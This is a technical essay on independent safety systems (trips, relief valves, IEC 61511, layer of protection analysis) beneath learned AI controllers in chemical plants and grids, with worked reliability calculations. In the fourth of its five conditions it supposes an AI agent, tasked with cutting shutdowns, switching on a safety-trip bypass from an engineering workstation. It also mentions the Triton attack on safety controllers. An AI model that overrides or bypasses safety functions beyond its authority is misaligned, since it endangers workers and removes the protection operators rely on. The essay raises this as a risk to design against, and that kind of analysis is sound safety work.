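# Independent safety systems beneath AI control of industrial plants and power grids

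## Control, protection and where AI sits in a plant or grid

Chemical plants, refineries and power grids have two kinds of automatic system. A control system keeps the equipment at the temperatures, pressures and flows that its owner wants. A protection system shuts the equipment down or disconnects it when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the control system is commanding. Engineers keep the two apart so that a fault in one does not disable the other. This separation matters more now that companies have begun to give some control tasks to learned controllers, programs whose behaviour comes from training and whose inner workings are hard to audit. If the protection system is good enough, an occasional bad decision by a learned controller will reduce production but kill no one. Engineers disagree about how far to rely on protection systems for this.

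A single gas vessel shows most of the parts of a plant's control and protection. One pipe brings gas in and another carries it to the next unit. If more gas enters than leaves, the pressure rises and can eventually rupture the steel. A pressure control loop adjusts a valve on the feed pipe to prevent this. If the loop fails to hold the pressure, a high-pressure alarm sounds in the control room and an operator can cut the feed by hand. At 50 bar, an automatic function closes a separate shutdown valve on the same pipe. At a higher pressure, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents the gas without electricity or software.

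### The control stack

The lowest level of the stack consists of sensors and valves, here a pressure transmitter and the control valve on the feed. Above them is the basic process control system (BPCS), which keeps a plant at its setpoints. For the vessel, it compares the measured pressure with the setpoint and opens or closes the valve slightly to reduce the gap. Most such loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which calculates the correction from the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. PID loops are simple and well understood. However, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that they depend on good tuning, which is difficult where the process is complex or changes over time.

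A supervisory optimiser sits above the BPCS and chooses the setpoints to meet economic goals. For example, it may shift production towards hours when electricity is cheap or run a unit harder when demand is high. On the vessel, it would set the pressure for the loop to hold. The operating margin is the difference between that pressure and the 50 bar at which protection acts. The operator is at the top and watches the screens, answers alarms and can override the levels below.

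Security agencies divide the same stack more finely, using the Purdue model. It runs from field devices at level 0, through local controllers, control-room systems and site-wide systems, to the business network at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the US and six other countries, places most predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically appear at levels 4 and 5, where they work on data exported from the plant.

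### Three places for a learned controller

The usual training method for a learned controller is reinforcement learning. The program tries out actions, mostly on a simulated plant, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns a measured state into an action) until the accumulated cost is as low as it can get it. The survey by Bloor and colleagues sets out the general problem as

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi_t(x_t,u_t,x_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}[x_t \in \mathbb{X}_t] \ge 1-\delta_t .$$

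Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x_t$ the state of the plant at step $t$, $u_t$ the action, and $\phi_t$ the cost of that step, such as energy use or distance from the setpoint. The safety condition, on the right, requires the state to stay inside an allowed set $\mathbb{X}_t$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta_t$, so the problem allows a small chance of leaving the set unless the designer sets $\delta_t$ to zero. Many training methods achieve less than this. They respect limits only in expectation, meaning on average over many runs, so a vessel could still overpressure in a single run. Bloor and colleagues consider this typically insufficient for engineering systems.

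A program trained in this way can occupy any of three positions. It can advise, reading plant data and recommending actions that a person accepts or rejects. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, began this way at a column that purifies butadiene. Operators there had been adjusting two valves by hand about every fifteen minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Changes in the weather made this hard to automate, according to *"A world's first" is now routine* by Yokogawa, the company that supplied the learned controller. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers trained the program on a simulator they had built from plant data, and for six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

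The AI can also move setpoints and leave the valves to a conventional controller. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025) compares this arrangement with direct control on a model of an air separation plant. In the layered version, the learned agent supplies targets to a model predictive controller. At each time step, the controller uses a linear model of the plant to calculate the moves that will reach those targets. Such a controller is easier to analyse than a neural network, but its linear model is an approximation, and tracking can be less accurate during large transitions. On the gas vessel, a learned optimiser in this position would raise or lower the target pressure but would not operate the valve.

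AI can also drive the valves directly. In January 2022, a program at ENEOS ran a column for 35 consecutive days with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. ENEOS and Yokogawa (2023) announced the program's formal adoption in March 2023, after a field test of almost a year. Control Global reports that by 2026 the program had been in service for more than four years, and that over the first year it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. These figures come from the plant's owner, and Yokogawa sponsored the article, so this is the companies' own account. It also covers only one column, which ENEOS chose because conventional control had not solved the problem there. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The engineers put rule-based limits around the program, kept the existing alarms and interlocks active and gave operators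 a way to switch it off.

Regulators treat this last position with more caution than the others. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classes the use of a learning system for direct process control as novel and expects an adequate assessment of its risks, though the references in its guidance date largely from the 1980s and 1990s. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. In all three positions, the learned controller belongs to the control side of the plant, and a separate system performs the function that closes the feed at 50 bar.

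### The safety instrumented system

That other system is a safety instrumented system (SIS). The process industries build it to an international standard, IEC 61511, whose 2003 edition India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009). An SIS has three parts. Sensors measure the process, a logic solver decides whether a limit has been crossed, and final elements, usually valves or switchgear, act on the process. Each protective task is a safety instrumented function (SIF), and one SIS may perform many. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) shows nearly the same vessel as the one above, with two pressure transmitters feeding a programmable safety controller that closes a shutdown valve. The final elements deserve the most scrutiny because, according to HSE, actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a trip, or automatic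 shutdown.

All three parts have to work within the process safety time, the interval between a failure and the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. If a jammed control valve would take the vessel from normal pressure to rupture in two minutes, a shutdown valve that takes three minutes to close gives no protection.

Sharing equipment between control and protection saves money, but a single fault can then cause an emergency and disable the response to it. If the pressure loop and the SIF used one transmitter and it stuck at a low reading, the loop would admit more gas and the SIF would not detect the rise in pressure. For this reason, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition prohibits such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. It also directs designers to look for less obvious links, such as deposits that could plug both the relief valve and the sensors.

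Engineers usually design an SIS to trip when it loses power. Compressed air or an energized solenoid holds the shutdown valve open against a spring. To trip the plant, the logic solver cuts the supply and the spring closes the valve. A cut cable, a dead power unit or a burst air line has the same effect, so the most common faults cause a visible shutdown rather than a hidden loss of protection. The drawback is spurious trips, which stop production unnecessarily. Some safe states take energy to reach, such as when a runaway reaction needs an injection of inhibitor or emergency cooling water. These functions cannot fail safe on loss of power, so the standard requires designers to compensate with backup supplies and monitoring that detects a broken circuit.

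Many SISs run on software, but few use machine learning. The same edition of the standard allows a general-purpose programmable controller to serve as the logic solver for functions of moderate reliability, based on its past record, but one condition of the formal assessment is that the system uses no artificial intelligence. The CISA guide says that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in a plant.

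### Failure on demand and the proof test

A shutdown valve may stand open for years before anyone needs it closed. If it seizes during that time, normal operation won't reveal the fault. Engineers therefore rate a protective function by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability that it won't work when needed. They keep this probability low with proof tests, which they run periodically to find hidden failures so they can be repaired.

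The link between the two is short enough to derive. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which dangerous hidden failures arise, and $T$ the time between proof tests. Shortly after a test the chance that the device has failed is close to zero. It grows roughly in proportion to time, reaches about $\lambda T$ just before the next test, and so averages

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

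The value for a whole function is approximately the sum of the values for its sensor, logic solver and final element. This approximation holds when the values are small and repairs are quick.

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* works through a valve with invented but reasonable figures. The valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant shuts down every four years to test it fully, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. The operator could add a partial test every three months that moves the valve a little without stopping production. This would catch a stuck valve or a blocked solenoid, which together account for 0.009 of the 0.016, and reduce the PFD to about 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would barely reduce it further, because the remaining failures, such as a valve that moves but does not seal, are found only at the four-yearly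 shutdown and contribute 0.014 by themselves. Real tests have similar gaps. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists components that a test would destroy, such as canisters of explosion suppressant, and others that nobody can test without exposing workers to toxic or high-pressure material.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) sort PFDs into four bands, each ten times stricter than the one before.

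| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Fails about once in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

The valve in the example, at 0.032 or 0.015, would limit its function to SIL 1. SIL 4 functions are rare in the process industries. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, designers are to avoid them where they reasonably can, because such high performance is hard to maintain over a plant's life. A person responding to an alarm typically does worse than any of these bands. HSE assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action once in ten demands, and once in a hundred at best.

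These calculations cover random hardware failures, such as those caused by wear and corrosion, which occur at a predictable rate. Wrong trip settings and programming errors are systematic failures, which according to the standard can't be quantified statistically. A SIL also sets design and software rules to prevent such errors, but no failure rate measures how well those rules have worked.

PFD is a probability of failure per demand, so its practical meaning depends on the demand rate, which is how many times a year the function has to act. For the vessel, every rise to 50 bar is one demand. HSE calls operation low-demand when demands come no more than once a year. Demands should also be much rarer than proof tests, so that operators find the seized valve during a test rather than in an emergency. Above one demand a year, the standard instead rates the function by dangerous failures per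 hour.

Much of the demand on a protection system comes from the control system. A designer may not claim that an ordinary basic process control system (BPCS) fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, however good its record. HSE adds that the BPCS's failures should not place more demands on the protection system than its designers anticipated. A learned controller does not change the shutdown valve or its probability of failure on demand (PFD), but it can change how often the valve has to close.

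### Grids, and four views of the protection underneath

Protective relays are the power grid's counterpart to the SIS. They detect a fault on a line, transformer or generator and open a breaker to isolate it. Remedial action schemes work on a wider scale. After a defined event, they shed load, trip generators or reconfigure the network to keep the system stable.

There are four current views on whether these protections are enough beneath a learned controller. The first is that independent protection limits any controller, because the trip at 50 bar depends only on the pressure. The second is that this is true only where the last line of defence cannot be reprogrammed, as with the relief valve. Its supporters cite Triton, an attack in which intruders reached a plant's safety controllers through their software. The third is that an optimiser can create danger without any intruder if its benefit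 comes from running closer to the limit, because it uses up the margin that the protection's designers assumed. The fourth is that machine learning should be used in the safety work itself. Myklebust and colleagues suggest, for instance, that an AI assistant could check hazard studies for conflicting assumptions and help to classify equipment failures. An engineer could easily hold both the first and fourth views, and the second and third are often held together. The disagreements are about whether learned control raises or lowers the demand rate, whether protection that runs on software stays independent when someone is trying to defeat it, whether margins and test intervals chosen for an older controller still hold under a new one, and whether machine help in a hazard study finds more than it causes people to miss.

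## How layer of protection analysis works

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is the calculation engineers use to decide whether a plant has enough protection. They multiply the frequency of a failure by the probability that each safeguard does not work, then compare the result with the accident frequency the company will tolerate. If the result is too high, the gap determines how reliable a new safety instrumented function (SIF) must be. The view that independent protection limits the harm any controller can cause depends on this multiplication, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of the controller and of each other.

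### From one scenario to a tolerable frequency

A LOPA scenario pairs one cause with one consequence. For the gas vessel, the cause is a pressure loop failure that drives the feed valve open, and the consequence is a rupture that kills someone. Teams usually take their scenarios from an earlier hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they examine how a process could deviate from its design and what each deviation would cause.

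The team first estimates how often the cause, or initiating event, occurs. A common figure for a control loop is 0.1 a year, or once in ten years. It then lists the safeguards and gives each a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Suppose that the operator fails to respond to the high-pressure alarm once in ten demands and that the relief valve fails to open once in a hundred. Without the automatic trip, the frequency of rupture is

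$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10^{-4}\ \text{per year},$$

or once in 10,000 years. A company that tolerates one such rupture in a million years ($10^{-6}$ a year) needs a further hundredfold reduction. The SIF that closes the feed at 50 bar must therefore have a PFD of no more than 0.01, which is where SIL 2 begins.

Many studies also multiply by conditional modifiers, such as the probabilities that a leak ignites, that someone is nearby, and that the person dies. The vessel calculation includes none, so it treats every rupture as fatal. If the target of $10^{-6}$ a year is meant to cover all the risk that a plant imposes on one worker, the target for a single vessel has to be lower, because a worker exposed to ten hazards at that frequency would face a total risk of $10^{-5}$ a year.

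### What a safeguard must do to count

A safeguard that earns credit in the multiplication is an independent protection layer. Two specialists at the British safety regulator and its laboratory, Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application*, quote four tests for one from the third part of IEC 61511:

- **Specific.** Its designers intended it to prevent or mitigate the event in question. A relief valve passes for overpressure if it can vent the full flow of the feed. General staff training does not pass.
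- **Independent.** It has no potential for a common-cause failure with any other layer that the study credits. It also has to be independent of the initiating event.
- **Dependable.** Its design deals with systematic errors as well as random failures.
- **Auditable.** Technicians can check regularly that it still works, for example with a proof test.

The vessel's alarm layer works only if the transmitter, the alarm, the operator and some means of stopping the feed all work. If the alarm takes its signal from the same transmitter as the pressure loop, a transmitter stuck at a low reading will both cause the overpressure and keep the alarm from sounding. If the operator's only way to cut the feed is the control valve that has jammed open, the alarm will sound but the operator won't be able to stop the feed. In either case the layer gets no credit in this scenario, though it may in another.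 The operator also needs enough time to act, so a human response would probably get no credit if the vessel could rupture within two minutes of the alarm.

### Failure rates, test intervals and a second channel

The PFD of the trip follows from the formula $\lambda T/2$. Suppose that the transmitter, logic solver and shutdown valve together develop dangerous failures that their self-diagnosis does not detect at a rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, or about once in 57 years. If technicians test the whole function once a year, or every 8,760 hours, then

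$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{2\times10^{-6} \times 8{,}760}{2} = 0.00876 .$$

The trip falls in the SIL 2 band and brings the vessel just inside its target.

| Step | Value | Frequency after this step, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop fails | 0.1 a year | $10^{-1}$ |
| Alarm and operator do not stop the feed | 0.1 | $10^{-2}$ |
| Relief valve does not open | 0.01 | $10^{-4}$ |
| SIF does not close the feed | 0.00876 | $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |

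The frequency of rupture would exceed the target of $10^{-6}$ if the control loop failed every eight and a half years instead of every ten, or if the annual test slipped by two months. A larger error could come from the alarm. If its equipment fails once in ten demands and the operator also fails once in ten, the layer fails with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$, and the frequency of rupture rises to $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$. Few of these inputs are accurate to within a factor of two, so a sensible team varies them to see whether the conclusion still holds.

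Adding a second channel with its own transmitter, logic solver and valve would give some margin, because either channel could stop the feed. If the two failed independently, the probability that both had failed by time $t$ after a test would be about $(\lambda t)^2$. Averaged over the test interval, this is $\lambda^2T^2/3$, or about 0.0001 here. On that assumption, the second channel would make the trip 86 times less likely to fail when needed.

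In practice some causes disable both channels at once. A technician may miscalibrate both transmitters on the same morning. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives the example of two transmitters with separate connections to the process, which can still plug at the same time because the same material flows past both. Engineers often represent these causes by a fraction $\beta$ of the failure rate, which gives

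$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda T]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}.$$

With $\beta$ at 10 per cent, the independent term is 0.00008 and the common-cause term is 0.00088. Shared causes therefore account for about nine tenths of the total, which is just under 0.001. The second channel makes the trip nine times more reliable, compared with 86 times if the channels failed independently. On this simple model, a third identical channel would barely help, because it would leave the common-cause term unchanged. Halving $\beta$ would reduce the total to about 0.0005. Using different makes of transmitter, or separate crews to calibrate them, can therefore improve reliability more than adding another copy of the same equipment.

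A shared cause does more damage when it affects two different layers. To meet the vessel's target, the probability that the trip and the relief valve both fail on the same demand must be no more than 0.0001. Multiplying their PFDs gives $0.01 \times 0.00876$, or 0.000088, which is just low enough. Suppose that deposits from the gas block both the relief valve and the trip's transmitter on one demand in a thousand. This cause alone would produce a rupture frequency of $10^{-5}$ a year, ten times the target, even though each device's individual PFD would hardly change.

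### What the control system may claim

In LOPA, the basic process control system (BPCS) can cause accidents, but it can also provide alarms and automatic responses that help prevent them. IEC 61511 therefore limits how much credit a study can give it. The 2016 edition expanded these limits and placed them in clauses 9.3 and 9.4. The corresponding clauses are 9.4 and 9.5 in the 2003 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, so older papers cite different clause numbers.

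Marszal, who has contributed to the American committee on the standard since 1994, reads out and explains the 2016 clauses in a Kenexis podcast series. Clause 8.2.2 sets the minimum failure rate that companies can assume for a BPCS at $10^{-5}$ per hour, which most round to 0.1 a year. He says engineers complain about this clause more than any other because control loops rarely fail that often. At the clause's rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year. He accepts that the figure is pessimistic for hardware but defends it for two reasons. First, it is also the boundary of SIL 1 for a function that works continuously, so anyone who claims a lower rate is claiming to have a safety-rated controller and should design and maintain it as one. Second, plants tend to manage control loops loosely, and people can often change a loop or switch it to manual without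 formal review.

The limit applies to the complete control function. Chambers and Pearson found studies that claimed credit for a single component with a failure rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour. In their example, a sensor, a logic solver and a valve fail at rates of $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$, $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. Each rate is below the limit, but they add up to exactly $10^{-5}$.

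Clause 9.3.2 caps the risk reduction from a BPCS protection layer at 10, which corresponds to a PFD of 0.1. If the vessel's alarm runs through the BPCS, it already has the maximum credit the standard permits. Clause 9.3.4 allows the team to credit at most one BPCS layer in a scenario where a BPCS failure is the initiating event, and at most two in any other scenario.

On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid inside tubes. If the liquid stops flowing, the tubes overheat and may burst into the fire. A full trip would put out the flame, but restarting means purging the firebox and relighting it, which can take long enough to spoil the product. Many operators therefore delay the trip and add a BPCS function that turns the burner down to a minimum when the flow drops. The BPCS may also sound an alarm when the tubes get hot. If the flow control loop caused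 the loss of flow, analysts can credit the alarm or the turndown but not both, and the turndown probably isn't independent because it uses the loop's own flow sensor. If a pump with a manual switch caused it, they can credit both.

Under clause 9.3.5, each BPCS layer must be separate enough from the initiating event and from the other BPCS layer to achieve the risk reduction claimed for it. Marszal's fault-tree calculations, which trace how component failures combine, suggest that two layers sharing only a central processor can together achieve a hundredfold risk reduction but not a thousandfold one. In his view, the layers need separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves. A backup controller on hot standby does not count as a separate layer because it shares circuitry and firmware with the primary controller and takes over only if the system detects that the primary has failed.

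### Buncefield and the studies that followed

An accident in Britain led to an unusual check on how well companies apply these rules. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire overfilled for about 26 minutes before the vapour ignited and exploded. Later guidance, based on the damage, assumes that such an explosion could kill people outdoors up to 250 metres from the tank and people in ordinary buildings up to 400 metres away. The investigators recommended that similar sites fit an automatic system to prevent overfilling. According to the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2008), it was to be physically and electrically separate from the tank gauging system, which measures the level during normal filling. A task group of regulators and companies proposed LOPA as the common method for deciding how reliable the overfill system should be.

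HSE then passed 15 of the completed studies to its laboratory for review. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven in detail and tabulated the figures from all 15. At 11 of the sites, both protection layers were alarms that relied on a person to stop the transfer. The other four had an automatic trip as one layer.

Many of the studies failed to show that their layers were independent. The review gives no total, but its case notes describe the problem in five of the seven detailed studies. At Company B, the gauge alarm and the supposedly independent high-level alarm both ran through one programmable controller. Company C's alarm and trip also appeared to share a controller. Companies D and E relied on the same operator to answer both alarms. In the reviewers' view, Company G's layers had too many common components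 to be effective. Company F's study counted the tank gauge both as the cause of the overfill and as part of the protection against it.

Other errors affected the numbers directly. Company E used the $\lambda T/2$ formula to calculate the PFD of a radar gauge. It stated that it tested the gauge once a year but entered a test interval of one month, which gave 0.00037 instead of 0.0045. Company G multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures. These two factors reduced the calculated risk tenfold, and neither belongs in a LOPA.

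The total frequency of initiating events ranged from 0.0002 a year in Company A's study to almost 12 a year in Company B's, a difference of about 50,000 times for much the same kind of accident. Part of the gap arose because Company A multiplied the failure probabilities of several human checks into its initiating event frequencies, while Company B counted each slip before anyone could catch it. Company B also made far more transfers. The reviewers still thought Company A's figures were unrealistically low, because it had treated each check as independent of the others. Only one of the 15 studies included a sensitivity analysis.

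Such errors could change the equipment a site needed. When the reviewers put more realistic values into Company B's study, the accident frequency rose about twentyfold and the trip's required rating rose from SIL 2 to SIL 3. But they also suspected that the company had overestimated some human errors, and concluded that the company needed at least SIL 2. Despite their faults, 11 of the 15 studies recommended a SIL-rated system, which the reviewers considered a good position.

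The sample was small, and the reviewers worked from documents without checking the sites. The studies also came from one industry soon after an accident had pushed companies to submit them, so the error rate may not apply to firms with longer experience of LOPA. On the other hand, filling a tank is a simple operation with a single level to watch, while a refinery unit has many more places where two layers could share a part.

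In December 2009, a joint group of regulators and companies published detailed guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The regulator then asked the 50 British sites with tanks of this kind for new studies. Chambers and Pearson report that companies supplied more evidence for their figures than before, but that some still counted a gauge's alarm as protection against accidents that began with the gauge failing. In one study, two operators checked the level in the same tank. The study gave each a one-in-a-thousand chance of error and multiplied the two to get a one-in-a-million chance that both would be wrong. But people who work together tend to make related mistakes, and according to the guidance a second check may add little or nothing to the first. None of the study teams listed a human-factors specialist.

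### A learned controller in the calculation

The clauses that Marszal reads out do not distinguish between a PID loop and a neural network, so a learned controller is subject to the same limits. The fuel-storage guidance defines the BPCS as everything needed for normal control of the tank level, including the alarms and the operators' response to them. By the same reasoning, a learned optimiser that sets the vessel's pressure is part of the BPCS even if it runs on its own server.

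If an error by the learned controller starts the scenario, analysts can credit only one other BPCS function against it. For example, if the rule-based limits and the alarms around the ENEOS program both ran in the BPCS, analysts could credit only one of them, for at most a tenfold risk reduction. The rest of the required reduction would have to come from outside the BPCS, through the safety instrumented system or mechanical devices such as a relief valve.

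The figure of 0.1 failures a year is harder to justify. The standard prevents engineers from assuming a much lower rate, but this does not show that a new controller achieves 0.1. Long experience with conventional loops suggests that 0.1 is pessimistic for them, but learned controllers have no comparable record. If a controller runs for $t$ years without a dangerous failure, and its failure rate is constant, the 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is about $3/t$ a year. Showing a rate below 0.1 would therefore take about 30 years without a dangerous failure. Four years without one, about as long as the ENEOS program has been in service, would show only that the rate is below about 0.75. Using 0.75 in the vessel calculation gives a rupture frequency of $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$, well above the target, though the controller's true failure rate may be much lower. Records from many identical controllers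 could provide enough evidence sooner, but engineers train these programs for particular plants, and retraining changes the program, so its earlier record may no longer apply.

The operator's response also becomes harder to credit when the program only gives advice. An operator who has accepted a bad recommendation must then recognise the resulting alarm as a sign that the recommendation was wrong. The reviewers found much the same dependency at the fuel depots, where a single operator often ran the transfer and answered the alarms. A study that gives the operator a PFD of 0.1 in this situation needs evidence that people reverse their decisions in time.

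Finally, a learned controller may handle several valves at once. A failed PID loop on the vessel drives only the feed valve, and the rest of the plant keeps operating normally. A learned controller could open the feed valve and close the outlet valve together, raising the pressure faster than in the original scenario. The team would have to check whether the operator still had time to respond, whether the shutdown valve could close soon enough, and whether the relief valve was large enough for the combined flow. Otherwise the study would credit these layers with protecting against an event they were not designed to handle.

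## The case that an independent safety system bounds any controller

It could take decades of operation to show that a learned controller rarely fails, and nobody can test a neural network's response to every possible state of a plant. Functional-safety engineers argue that a plant can use a learned controller without such evidence, as long as the plant's safety depends on the protection system beneath it instead. The gas vessel's trip has only one task, and a technician can test it by applying 50 bar to the transmitter and watching the shutdown valve close.

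The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) explains why learned functions are harder to assure. Engineers normally check a program against a specification, but a learned program gets its behaviour from data. If the data leave out an important case, the program may get that case wrong, and more data from ordinary operation can make it worse at rare events. A program that keeps learning in service also moves away from the version engineers tested. A fixed trip avoids these problems, although its designers can still choose the wrong limit.

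A short calculation shows how a trip can limit a controller that nobody understands. Let $r$ be the fastest rate at which the vessel's pressure can rise, with the feed valve wide open and the outlet shut. The supply pressure and the size of the pipe determine $r$. Let $\tau$ be the time from the moment the pressure reaches the trip point until the shutdown valve has closed. Then

$$p_{\text{peak}} \le p_{\text{trip}} + r\tau .$$

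Suppose the vessel ruptures at 70 bar, $r$ is 30 bar a minute and the trip takes 20 seconds. The pressure then peaks at no more than 50 + 10 = 60 bar. The formula has no term for the controller, so as long as the trip works, no sequence of commands to the two valves can burst the vessel.

### Five conditions

The argument depends on five conditions, and each of them can fail on the gas vessel.

1. The hazard must show in a variable that the trip measures. Suppose an optimiser moves the vessel between 25 and 45 bar several times an hour to follow electricity prices. Each cycle strains the steel, and after enough cycles a weld may crack. The pressure never reaches 50 bar, so the trip never acts. Engineers could limit the number of cycles, but only if they had foreseen the problem. TR 5469 defines a safety function in relation to a specific hazardous event, so a hazard that nobody has identified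 has no function to prevent it.

2. A safe state must exist, and the trip must be able to reach it. Closing the feed stops the pressure from rising and makes the vessel safe. But suppose the gas is nitrogen, and the next unit uses it to keep air out of a tank of solvent. If the feed stays closed for long, air could enter the tank and form an explosive mixture.

3. The trip must act within the process safety time. Suppose a slower valve increases the trip's response time to 45 seconds. If only the feed valve fails open and the pressure rises at 15 bar a minute, the peak is about 61 bar and the vessel survives. If a learned controller also shuts the outlet, the pressure rises at 30 bar a minute and reaches 70 bar after 40 seconds, before the valve has closed.

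4. The controller must have no authority over the trip's sensors, logic or valves. Suppose technicians can bypass the trip from an engineering workstation, and the company lets an AI agent use that workstation to tune control loops. An agent with the goal of reducing unplanned shutdowns could switch on the bypass. CISA and its partner agencies name bypasses of safety processes among the significant risks of AI in plants. The Triton attack showed that human intruders can gain such access too.

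5. The trip must face about as many demands as its designers assumed. If they expected one demand in ten years and a learned optimiser drives the pressure to 50 bar every month, the vessel has much less protection than they calculated.

More demands increase the risk, but only up to a limit. A hidden fault in the trip does no harm until the next demand. Suppose that hidden faults arise $\lambda$ times a year, demands arrive at random $D$ times a year, and technicians test the trip every $T$ years. If $\lambda T$ is small and staff repair the trip after each failure, the pressure gets past the trip about

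$$f \approx \lambda\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-DT}}{DT}\right)$$

times a year. The term in large brackets is the probability that a demand arrives before the next proof test. When demands are rare, it is close to $DT/2$, and $f$ is the usual product of the demand rate and the probability of failure on demand (PFD). When demands are frequent, it approaches 1 and $f$ approaches $\lambda$. The trip in the LOPA example develops 0.0175 hidden faults a year and has an annual test, which gives these results:

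| Demands on the trip | Failures to stop the pressure, per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.00085 | 1,200 years |
| One a year | 0.0064 | 155 years |
| One a month | 0.016 | 62 years |
| One a day | 0.0175 | 57 years |

The trip therefore limits how often accidents happen even if the controller misbehaves every day, but the limit is weak. If the relief valve prevents a rupture in 99 of every 100 cases where the trip fails, the vessel ruptures about once in 5,700 years, or 175 times as often as the company's target of once in a million years. The true rate would probably be higher, because frequent closing wears the shutdown valve. On the other hand, trips stop production, so the owner of a plant that tripped every month would have a strong reason to switch the controller off.

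### Degrees of separation

Whether a controller has authority over the trip depends largely on what equipment it shares with the safety system. The 61508 Association, an industry group named after the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508, describes four ways to arrange the logic solvers of the basic process control system (BPCS) and the safety instrumented system (SIS) in its 2017 guidance, *Integrated and Separate?*

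| Arrangement | What stays separate | What the two systems share |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Logic solvers, input and output modules, networks, engineering workstations | Nothing |
| Interfaced | The same equipment | A simple data link between the logic solvers |
| Integrated | Logic solvers, input and output modules | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation |
| Common | Input and output modules, and sometimes processors | A logic solver, and sometimes a rack and a network for the modules |

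In 2017 the association considered air-gapped systems a legacy design. Integrated systems were becoming more common, but few plants ran control and protection in one logic solver.

Integrating the control and safety systems can save owners money because they have less equipment to buy and maintain. It can also improve safety. A common platform may detect more of its own faults. A supplier that makes both systems can look for causes that would disable both, and avoid them by giving each system different hardware and software. An outside body then certifies the result. Owners of air-gapped systems usually rely on different suppliers having different design teams, which gives only indirect assurance that the two systems won't fail together.

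The main objection is that certifying the equipment covers only some common-cause failures. In an integrated or common system, one team may engineer, modify and maintain both control and protection, and could make the same mistake in each. The 61508 Association therefore recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers. It also warns that cyber security risks grow with integration. On a common platform, control and protection share a security zone, with no firewall between them. As the LOPA example showed, a small loss of independence can cancel much of the benefit of a second layer.

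Learned control strengthens the case for separation. Engineers already change the BPCS far more often than the SIS, and plants keep the two apart partly so that these changes do not disturb the protection. Retraining a controller adds to the changes. On an integrated system with one workstation, only a password or access setting may stop an AI agent with permission to edit control logic from changing the trip. An interfaced design is safer if the link carries data only out of the trip, because the optimiser can then read the trip's status but cannot change the trip. CISA and its partners recommend a similar pattern for AI outside the plant network, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent access to the network.

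### What standards and official guidance provide

TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and the arrangement that functional-safety engineers have in mind here, in which a conventional safety function protects equipment under AI control. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. The report includes an example of a scheme that sorts uses of AI into levels. Levels A and B are for AI inside a safety function or in its development. Level C is for AI outside the function that can affect it indirectly, such as by raising or lowering the demand rate. Level D is for AI that has no effect on the function because engineers have segregated it and controlled its behaviour.

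The difference between Levels C and D matters most for controllers that engineers cannot verify. At Level D, engineers can apply the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards whatever kind of AI they use, and the program may keep learning in service. At Level C, the program must finish learning before deployment, and the report identifies no adequate method for the class of AI that is hardest to verify.

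An optimiser that chooses the vessel's pressure can change how often the pressure reaches 50 bar, so it seems to belong at Level C however well engineers have isolated the trip. They could reply that the design already assumes a pessimistic demand rate that covers the optimiser's effect. This is reasonable if they have evidence for the rate, but separate wiring does not provide that evidence. The scheme is only an example in a report that nobody has to follow.

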